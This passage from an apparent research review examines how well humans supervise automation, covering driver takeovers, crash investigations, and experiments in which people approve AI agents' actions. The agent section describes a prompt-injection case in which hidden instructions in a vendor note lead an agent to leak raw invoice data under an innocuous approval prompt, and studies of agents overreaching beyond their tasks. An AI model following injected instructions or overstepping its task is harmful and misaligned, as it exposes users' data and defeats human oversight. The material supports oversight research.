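where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median driver would take 2.4 seconds, but one driver in twenty would take more than 5.3 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7.4. A time budget equal to the mean would run out before about 40% of drivers had made any input. With a budget of 7 seconds, about one driver in 70 would still have done nothing. The true figure could be worse, because a driver who has fallen asleep doesn't belong on the same curve.

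Drivers also need time after the first input to complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore write the time budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

Researchers in the reviewed experiments recommended takeover time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so on average drivers spent less than a third of the recommended time on their first response. Researchers often use a budget of 7 seconds for distracted drivers. However, one study found that drivers had low situation awareness with that budget, and another concluded that it might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

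In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, drivers given more time to take over used about half of the extra time before their first input, which left the rest for the manoeuvre. With a budget of 3 seconds, they took over after 1.14 seconds on average, leaving 1.86 seconds. With a budget of 7 seconds, they took over after 3.04 seconds, leaving 3.96.

Liang and colleagues describe the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. When the budget is too short, drivers overreact or crash. With more time, they can look around and respond smoothly. When the budget is longer than needed, the takeover becomes inefficient and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it.

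Liang and colleagues drew this curve from qualitative evidence, and experiments have yet to establish its exact shape. The evidence against short time budgets is much stronger than the evidence against long ones. Short budgets cause collisions, while Liang and colleagues expect that with long budgets safety levels off and comfort and efficiency decline. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

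A car can't always offer a long time budget, however. To give 10 seconds' notice at 130 km/h, it would have to detect the problem from 361 metres away. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles. Liang and colleagues favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation, but before issuing a request, the car would have to predict how long that driver will take to respond.

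### What drivers know when they take over

A driver can start steering within two seconds without knowing there is a car in the next lane. Researchers therefore measure situation awareness separately from takeover time. In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), they freeze the simulation and ask the driver about the surroundings. In another method, SPAM, they ask questions while the task continues.

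Questions about situation awareness can disturb the task they are meant to measure. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, instead calculated a single score from pupil size, the length of fixations and the length of the jumps between them, all recorded in the five seconds before the takeover request. The score helped to predict how quickly drivers pressed a "takeover" button. But the researchers didn't check it against what the drivers knew about the road, so the score is better evidence of readiness to respond than of awareness. They could use only 108 of their 168 trials because of incomplete recordings and other problems.

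A third method is to ask drivers afterwards what was around them. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, did this after a difficult takeover in a simulator. Participants read a scrolling text for about six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then moved into the left lane, revealing a stationary car, and a takeover request gave the driver 8 seconds to act. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left lane. Drivers could see both in the mirror at first, but three seconds after the request the nearer one was in their blind spot. The text had stopped two seconds before the request, so drivers had about five seconds to find that car and judge its speed.

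Of 113 drivers, 50 collided with another vehicle, most often the first of the two fast cars. Many presumably dealt with the obstacle they had been alerted to but hit a car they had not noticed. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and waited for both cars to pass.

Afterwards, participants got a diagram showing only their own car and the obstacle. They added the other vehicles they had seen and marked each as faster, slower or equally fast. They got one point, up to a maximum of three, for each vehicle with the right position and speed. Those who had collided scored lower on average, which fits the idea that they lacked situation awareness. But the difference was modest (p = 0.04), and the drivers filled in the diagram after they knew how the takeover had ended, so a collision might have affected what they remembered.

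Other experiments also suggest that drivers recover physical control before they understand the situation. Schnebelen and colleagues describe a study in which making a reading task or similar distraction harder did not delay drivers in putting their hands back on the wheel, but did make their takeovers worse. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) summarises research in which drivers reacted fastest when the request to take over came 3 seconds before the problem, and most safely when it came 7 seconds before. Another study found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. Measuring only how quickly drivers first use the controls would therefore make the 3-second warning look best.

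### How long control stays unstable

Drivers don't drive normally straight after a takeover. Gruden and colleagues combined data from two simulator experiments in which people took over four times in each city drive. Drivers' weaving and speed settled within 8 to 10 seconds of the takeover, but their heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, took longer. In the earlier studies that Gruden and colleagues reviewed, takeover requests came an average of 6 seconds before the problem, so a typical driver would still have been settling when they reached it.

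How long drivers take to stabilize after taking over depends on what counts as stable. In three experiments that Gruden and colleagues cite, drivers said "stable" when they felt able to handle the car fully, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. They took longer when there was an accident on the road ahead. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. This is more clearly dangerous than a raised heart rate, which needn't impair driving.

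One reason may be that steering depends on continuous practice. Manual drivers look where the car should go, and their hands follow. When the car steers itself, this link between gaze and hands breaks down, according to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. The paper describes an experiment in which drivers avoided obstacles less steadily after automatic steering than in manual driving, even though they had looked further ahead. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) lists poorer manual driving, delayed responses and harsher avoidance manoeuvres among the effects of automation found in simulators.

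What the driver was doing before the takeover also affects how it goes. In a study by Choi and colleagues, which Gruden and colleagues also cite, a mentally demanding task delayed the lane change that resolved the situation, and a visually demanding task made the steering less steady afterwards. Drivers who touch the wheel equally quickly could therefore have quite different problems after that.

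### Faults without an alert

A takeover request signals when the driver should act, and often roughly why, but some faults occur without one. Soares and colleagues distinguish system limits, which the manufacturer knows about and describes in the manual, from malfunctions such as sensor failures and software errors, which the designers did not foresee. The car can also reach a known limit without alerting the driver if it doesn't detect the limit.

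*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment with 32 drivers in a Level 2 car. When the steering system reached its limit in a bend, every driver crossed into the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to begin steering, including the time to move their hands to the wheel. This was well under the 2.72-second average in the meta-analysis but too slow for the bend. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the drivers could not override it with the accelerator. Half of the participants had received information like that in a real owner's manual.

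In both scenarios, the driver could at least feel the car do something wrong, but a car's failure to act is harder to notice. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), who all worked at Volvo Cars, tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with real cars on a track in Sweden. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers, and the main results come from 76 of them. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed these 76 drivers' responses in more detail.

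Participants supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while their car followed another at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver sat in the back. The researchers had told participants to watch the road throughout and intervene when necessary, and had warned them that the system might not handle objects in the lane. Participants who looked away too often or too long got a reminder. Then the road led over a crest, from which they could see either an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 11 seconds ahead. The leading car soon hid the object, then swerved out of the lane when the participant's car was about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, from the object. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning.

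Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. The drivers who crashed were looking at the object, but about a third of them never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never began to steer, and none braked.

Holding the wheel made little difference to whether drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Both groups began to steer at about the same time. A device that checked only for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road would have missed many drivers who were about to crash.

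Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. In a questionnaire after the drive, 95% of the 21 who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. All 21 reported high trust in the automation to handle the situation. Another 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object, and none of the 26 low-trust drivers hit it. But drivers answered these questions after they knew whether they had crashed, and those who had crashed had a reason to say they were relying on the car.

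An analysis of where drivers looked in the 30 minutes before the danger appeared found that 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road ahead. They may have missed chances to learn how the car behaved, or been slower to realise what the object meant when it came into view. Expectation and inattention could both have contributed to the crashes.

This was a silent error, and drivers had to notice the car's failure to respond to the object more than the object itself. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h. Drivers who first saw the object clearly at 60 metres could therefore wait at most 1.7 seconds before braking. Anyone who used that time to see whether the car would brake by itself could no longer stop before the object, though they might still have steered around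 it.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a warning could have helped by prompting drivers to think about a collision sooner. Later test-track experiments with the same event support this: drivers responded more safely when an automated system issued a takeover request first. But a car can warn of an obstacle only if it detects the obstacle or receives information about it.

### What simulators leave out

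Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel less need to hurry than on a motorway, which would make the measured times too long. The test track had a milder version of this problem, since the drivers knew they were in an experiment and the obstacles were soft.

Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be in daily use. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, which often meant several takeovers in one session. People were a second faster if they had already done a takeover, and about half a second faster if they could anticipate the request. Almost all the studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed began with a practice drive, which usually included switching between manual and automated driving. A car owner might go weeks without a request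 and not expect the next one.

Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in experiments with simple scenarios, no secondary task and low-fidelity simulators. Only 8 of the 36 studies they examined reported a crash rate, so it is often impossible to tell whether a quick takeover was also safe.

The averages also leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who doesn't react within the time budget has no takeover time, which makes the published means too low. If 95 of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and the other five do nothing, the mean takeover time is still 2.5 seconds. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five of their 118 participants for technical problems or improper takeovers, such as "no response to take-over request".

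## Field studies and crash investigations of drivers who supervise automation

Takeovers in manufacturers' own records are faster on average than those in experiments. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from a study of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. That is less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis of experiments. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average is so close to the lowest that the slowest manufacturer can't have supplied more than about 14% of the cases.

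Manufacturers collect such data mostly while testing automated vehicles, usually with trained employees at the wheel. Uber's test operators had advantages that a car owner reading a message lacks. They had at least three weeks of training, including practice with motorised dummies on a closed course, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Uber told them to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and they knew that the system was unfinished.

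Takeover records also leave out every fault that nobody noticed. If the car drifts toward a cyclist and corrects itself while the operator is looking elsewhere, the log shows no problem. The 1.14-second average therefore measures how fast people act on the problems they notice, but not how many they notice.

### Attention over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, studied volunteers who drove a Volvo for a month with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that steers and keeps the distance to the car ahead. When they first got the car, they showed signs of disengagement about equally often with and without automation. After a month of using Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show such signs as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Adaptive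 cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* repeated the analysis with 29 other people in three groups. In the third and fourth weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but the pattern differed between groups. One group hardly changed over the month because its members were often distracted from the start. They were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The researchers couldn't say whether changes in the car's software explained the differences between groups. One or two unusual drivers might also explain them, since each group had only 9 or 10 people.

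In another IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove Teslas with Autopilot, also a Level 2 system, for more than 19,000 km. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km, and typically responded in about three seconds by briefly touching the steering wheel, CBT News reported. Many learned the timing of the reminders well enough to stop them from escalating, and some used this to continue distracting activities, according to IIHS. Because drivers could silence a warning without looking at the road, the three-second responses show only that they could reach the wheel, although that speed would be respectable in a takeover experiment.

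None of these studies measured how many faults drivers caught, because the researchers did not introduce any. Drivers may also have waited for quiet stretches of road before doing other things, which would make their distraction less dangerous than it appears from the percentages.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated system did all the driving on a premapped route. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

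| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Approaches at about 72 km/h | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend, with the pedestrian in the normal field of view | Looking down |
| About 2.0 | Passes the last point at which full braking would stop it in time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
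| About 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Has not yet acted |
| 0.02 | Still on course to hit the pedestrian | Starts to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and other. After each change, the software no longer used her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms and the operator would have time to take over, but the alert didn't sound until that second had passed.

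About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. No alert came in time for her to prevent the collision, so she would have had to notice the pedestrian herself.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The lower figure allows for the bend, since drivers seldom look outside their lane while steering through one. Once the car was on the straight, the operator would have had 1.9 seconds to reach full braking. That is little time even for someone watching the road. In the model based on takeover experiments, drivers without a visual task took an average of 1.95 seconds to respond to an audible request. Braking a little too late to stop would still have slowed the car before impact and might have given the woman time to get clear.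 The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, a share similar to that of the most distracted group in the Volvo study. Her experience suggested that she could look away safely. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times.

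The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching television is a more deliberate breach than the lapses in laboratory experiments, but other operators had broken Uber's phone rule too. Uber caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, although supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

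Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with emergency braking on, varying the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results assume perfect sensors, but they suggest that an ordinary production safety feature would have protected the pedestrian better than the human operator did.

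### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined a much larger set of crashes in its investigation of Autopilot. The investigation began with Teslas that had hit emergency and road maintenance vehicles. NHTSA found that in 16 such crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. In the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, Fortune (2022) reported. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

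NHTSA's investigation eventually covered 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Analysts set aside 377 of them because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

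For 109 of the frontal crashes, analysts could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, for 5 to 10 seconds in 40, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and for less than 2 seconds in 8. More than half of the drivers had at least five seconds, the shortest time that researchers recommend allowing for a takeover. Among 135 crashes with data on what drivers did, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

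These figures show that drivers had enough time to react in many of the crashes, but they don't show what the drivers were thinking. Some may not have seen the hazard, while others may have seen it and expected the car to brake, as many drivers apparently did in Volvo's test-track experiment. Analysts also knew where the hazard was when they judged how long it had been visible. A stopped truck 10 seconds ahead on a motorway is about 300 metres away, and a driver might need a few seconds to realise that it isn't moving.

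In another 55 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Pulling the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering, but the cruise control still maintained the car's speed. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds later. Drivers also had to touch the wheel to answer attention warnings, and doing so with a little more force could turn off the automatic steering.

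NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged before Tesla's December 2023 recall. Some drivers crashed even while meeting Tesla's own criteria for attention. When it closed the case, NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently contributed. It also found that Tesla was an outlier among manufacturers because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where it would operate. These results may therefore be worse than those for other Level 2 systems.

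### Hands-free systems

Some newer Level 2 cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using such a system, BlueCruise. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at nearly 120 km/h, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions. Much as in Volvo's experiment, another car had just swerved out of the lane ahead, leaving a stationary vehicle in the Ford's path.

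In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked away from the road, distracted by the car's infotainment system. The camera should have detected this, but even a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone. The monitoring system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, so she could have used a phone there without triggering an alert.

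The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about supervision because the NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol and going about 43 km/h over the limit in a work zone. In both crashes, the conditions were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems. That left the drivers as the only safeguard, and the devices meant to keep them attentive counted a glance, or gaze in the right direction, as attention.

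### Warnings that come too late

In some cars, even drivers who respond promptly to warnings have too little time to take over. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in China with two experienced drivers, basing the tests on two real crashes from 2022. In one of the crashes, a car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its automatic steering switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail, and the driver reacted about 1.65 seconds later.

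On the track, the cars drove through two bends at speeds from 60 to 120 km/h. In 4 of the 12 combinations of car, bend and speed, the car left its lane. The lane-departure warning came only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before the car left the lane, and lane keeping switched off as soon as the warning sounded. Even a driver who matched the manufacturers' average response time of 1.14 seconds would have had to notice the drift before the warning to stay in the lane.

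Neither car issued a takeover request, so Li and colleagues treated the warnings as requests. Each car also faced eight arrangements of obstacles, for a total of 16 tests. The cars stopped in three tests, gave a warning without stopping in four, and failed to recognise the obstacle in nine. Both missed an overturned car, a traffic cone and a cardboard box. One car stopped for a stationary car with a pedestrian beside it, but at the same speed did not recognise a stationary car on its own. A driver who had seen it stop would have had good reason to expect it to stop again.

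Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over speed control. They calculated these times rather than measuring them directly, starting from 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers intervened because the car had not recognised an obstacle. They added the 0.47 seconds of warning that one car gave before leaving its lane to get the steering time, and the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis to get the speed control time. These proposed minimums are much less reliable than the measured warning times, because the drivers had been told to wait until a collision was at most two seconds away if the car did nothing, and they did not take over in the bends at all.

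### Why crashes do not give a detection rate

Crash files seldom include the faults that drivers corrected, and very different detection rates can produce the same number of crashes. Suppose Level 2 cars fail to respond to 10,000 obstacles in a year and drivers avoid 9,900 of them, or 99%. Investigators would have 100 crashes to study, the same number as if the cars had failed only 200 times and drivers had avoided half of the obstacles. The files might look the same in both cases, with 82% of drivers braking late or not at all.

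The number of crashes involving partial automation is uncertain. Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of US crashes reported to the police set off airbags. NHTSA explains that the car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. The data Ford's cars transmitted did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. The NTSB concluded that federal data on crashes with partial automation are probably incomplete, and it has called for requirements on crash recording and automatic notification.

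Takeover logs have the opposite gap, because they include the faults that people caught but not the ones they missed. Uber's operators could mark a takeover as "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous. Comparing those entries with the company's crashes would give a rough ratio of catches to harmful misses. But some takeovers would have been unnecessary because the car was about to brake anyway, and many missed errors do no harm. To calculate a detection rate, a company would have to work out what the car would have done without each takeover and search recordings of uneventful trips for errors that nobody noticed.

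## Experiments in which people approve or check the work of AI agents

Experiments with planted errors can measure detection rates, which crash files and takeover logs can't provide. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran experiments with agents that write code, run commands, send messages or shop online. Average detection rates ranged from 14% to 60%, with the lowest rate in the largest study.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

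In Anthropic's test of manual approval, only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command that replaced one of their permission prompts. Allowing for chance, the plausible range is about 12% to 16%. If everyone who read the command rejected it, about one tester in seven read it.

However, some testers may have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic gives no measure of their coding skill and describes the commands only as clearly dangerous. An automated check blocked 89% of the commands, which suggests that a knowledgeable reader could have recognized the danger from the text.

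It is also unclear how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3%, as Claude Code's users do, their d′ would be only about 0.8, compared with about 3.7 for the students who searched for tools among blurred objects. People who look at a clearly dangerous command can usually tell it from a harmless one better than a d′ of 0.8 implies, so a figure this low would suggest that most testers weren't looking.

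Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester got only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who read every prompt get through fewer in an hour, so the testers who reached 50 may have included more who had been clicking quickly from the start. The two groups may also have been doing different coding work.

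Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, but the overall average limits how large the late group could have been. If detection in the middle of sessions was between 5% and 17%, the late group included at most about 28% of the testers, or roughly 300 people, who would have caught about 15 commands. The group could have been much smaller, which would make the 5% very imprecise.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. They may have been tired, or dozens of harmless prompts may have taught them that the next one would probably be harmless too. A break would help only with the tiredness.

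Anthropic published the result to justify making its automated check the default, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a low figure for human review. It used an outside vendor, but the company's test design may still have influenced the result. The result is good evidence that people who click through prompts in an unfamiliar test environment miss most dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about a developer reviewing one change to a live database. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

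### Errors that the prompt does not show

Even a careful reviewer can't catch an error if the approval prompt leaves out the information needed to recognise it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

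Hossain and colleagues tested 80 unpaid volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe requests. Twenty saw a conventional prompt that briefly described the action but left out the user's original restriction and the agent's earlier steps. They caught 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%), wrongly rejected 10 of 120 safe ones (8%), and took a median of 16.3 seconds. Volunteers who also saw the restriction and a full log of the agent's steps caught 68% of unsafe requests but took 38.6 seconds.

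With the conventional prompt, volunteers approved 73% of all requests even though half were unsafe. Unlike in the prevalence experiments, rarity can't explain this reluctance to refuse. The volunteers may have seen no specific reason to refuse, or assumed that an agent's requests would mostly be legitimate.

### Approving actions that nobody requested

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, meaning they went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

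The three groups had different ways of giving permission:

- In the first group, participants approved or denied every action.
- In the second, a language model had screened the actions beforehand. It let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- In the third, participants began by writing a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

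| | Every action prompted | Model-screened | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| All overreach carried out | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

People who approved every action individually stopped about 60% of the overreach and denied about 6% of the necessary actions. Screening raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39% to 70%, which should have made people more suspicious if they noticed it. People whose prompts were screened spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but they approved slightly more of the overreach, a difference that could easily be chance.

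Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would find helpful, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Without the airport call, the group's approval rate falls to 32%. However, the rule writers received 56 prompts for kinds of overreach that they had individually ruled out before the simulation, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or stopped thinking about what they wanted.

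### Why the rule writers' approval rate is hard to interpret

The rule writers' 66.8% approval rate may be high because of who was asked, not because writing rules made people less careful. The assistant asked rule writers only about actions for which they had chosen "ask first". Ten of the 35 chose "never" for private information, so the assistant never asked them about their bank transactions or messages. These ten were probably the people most likely to refuse, and leaving them out raises the approval rate even if writing rules has no effect on anyone's judgment.

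Counting every instance of overreach avoids this problem. The assistant carried out 60.4% of these instances under participants' own rules, still about 20 percentage points more than when people had to approve each action. So the missing prompts explain only part of the gap.

Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random but later recruited more people only for the rule-writing group. These later recruits made up 19 of the group's 35 members and could have differed from the randomly assigned participants. In the first round alone, rule writers still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, though with only 16 rule writers, the plausible range was about 10 to 40 points.

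The random first round is reasonable evidence that the rule-writing setup as a whole let more overreach through, but it doesn't show that writing the rules was responsible. Rule writers also had an extra setup step, saw fewer prompts and watched some actions run automatically. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they may have felt that being asked was enough protection. To isolate the effect of writing rules, a researcher could have one group write rules, give the same rules to a second group, and show both groups the same prompts.

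### Watching an agent use the web

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues studied passive monitoring with 22 people and websites that contained 16 manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favour. Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, doing eight others. Participants could pause a recording, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping ahead. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

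According to the paper's table, participants avoided ten of the manipulations more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone, did equally well on four, and did worse on two. The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 14. When settings were preselected to the user's disadvantage, avoidance rose from 33% alone to 80% with the agent. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

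But supervisors noticed manipulation less often. They reported seeing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation without recognising it. In other cases the agent may have avoided the manipulation by itself. The avoidance rate therefore measures how well the person and the agent did together, not how often the person detected a manipulation.

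Supervisors also tended to look only where the agent was working. One participant said of the products on a shopping site, "I did not even see other ones." This habit would make it especially hard to notice when the agent failed to consider something it should have.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports a rare case in which nobody planted the errors. In three real experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of one group of agents' errors. These figures probably understate how well the person could recognise errors, because agents often corrected themselves or each other first. But a record of corrections can't include errors that nobody noticed, so the person may have caught an even smaller share of all errors.

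### Defects in finished code

Developers increasingly let an agent complete a task and check the result at the end. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, such as adding up members' bills or merging class timetables. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic tests did not detect, and in two it had a defect that made the tests fail. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

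Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The plausible range is about 29% to 51%, or somewhat wider given that most people contributed two results. They recognised four more defects but didn't fix them, so the detection rate was about 45%.

Success depended heavily on the defect. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed this. In the timetable task, the code wrongly merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. A different six tasks could easily have produced an average well above or below 39%.

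In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge whether AI-generated assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Developers can use assertions to test AI-written code, but a wrong assertion can let a faulty program through or reject a good one. Each participant judged about ten assertions, half of them wrong. Participants recognised 49% of the wrong assertions and mistakenly rejected 26% of the right ones. Flipping a coin would have rejected about half of each.

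Results for some functions were worse than these averages suggest. For a function that finds the items two lists have in common, 10% of participants rejected the wrong assertion and 8% rejected the right one. For a function that matches brackets, 82% rejected the wrong assertion and 82% rejected the right one. In both cases, participants seem to have judged whether that kind of line looked right in general, but couldn't tell the two versions apart. These were among the most extreme results from the 26 functions, and only a small group judged each version. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes.

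### Where the checking broke down

Most people in the coding experiment made some effort to check. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace what happened to each of the 43 unresolved silent defects.

| What happened | Defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
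| A check exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

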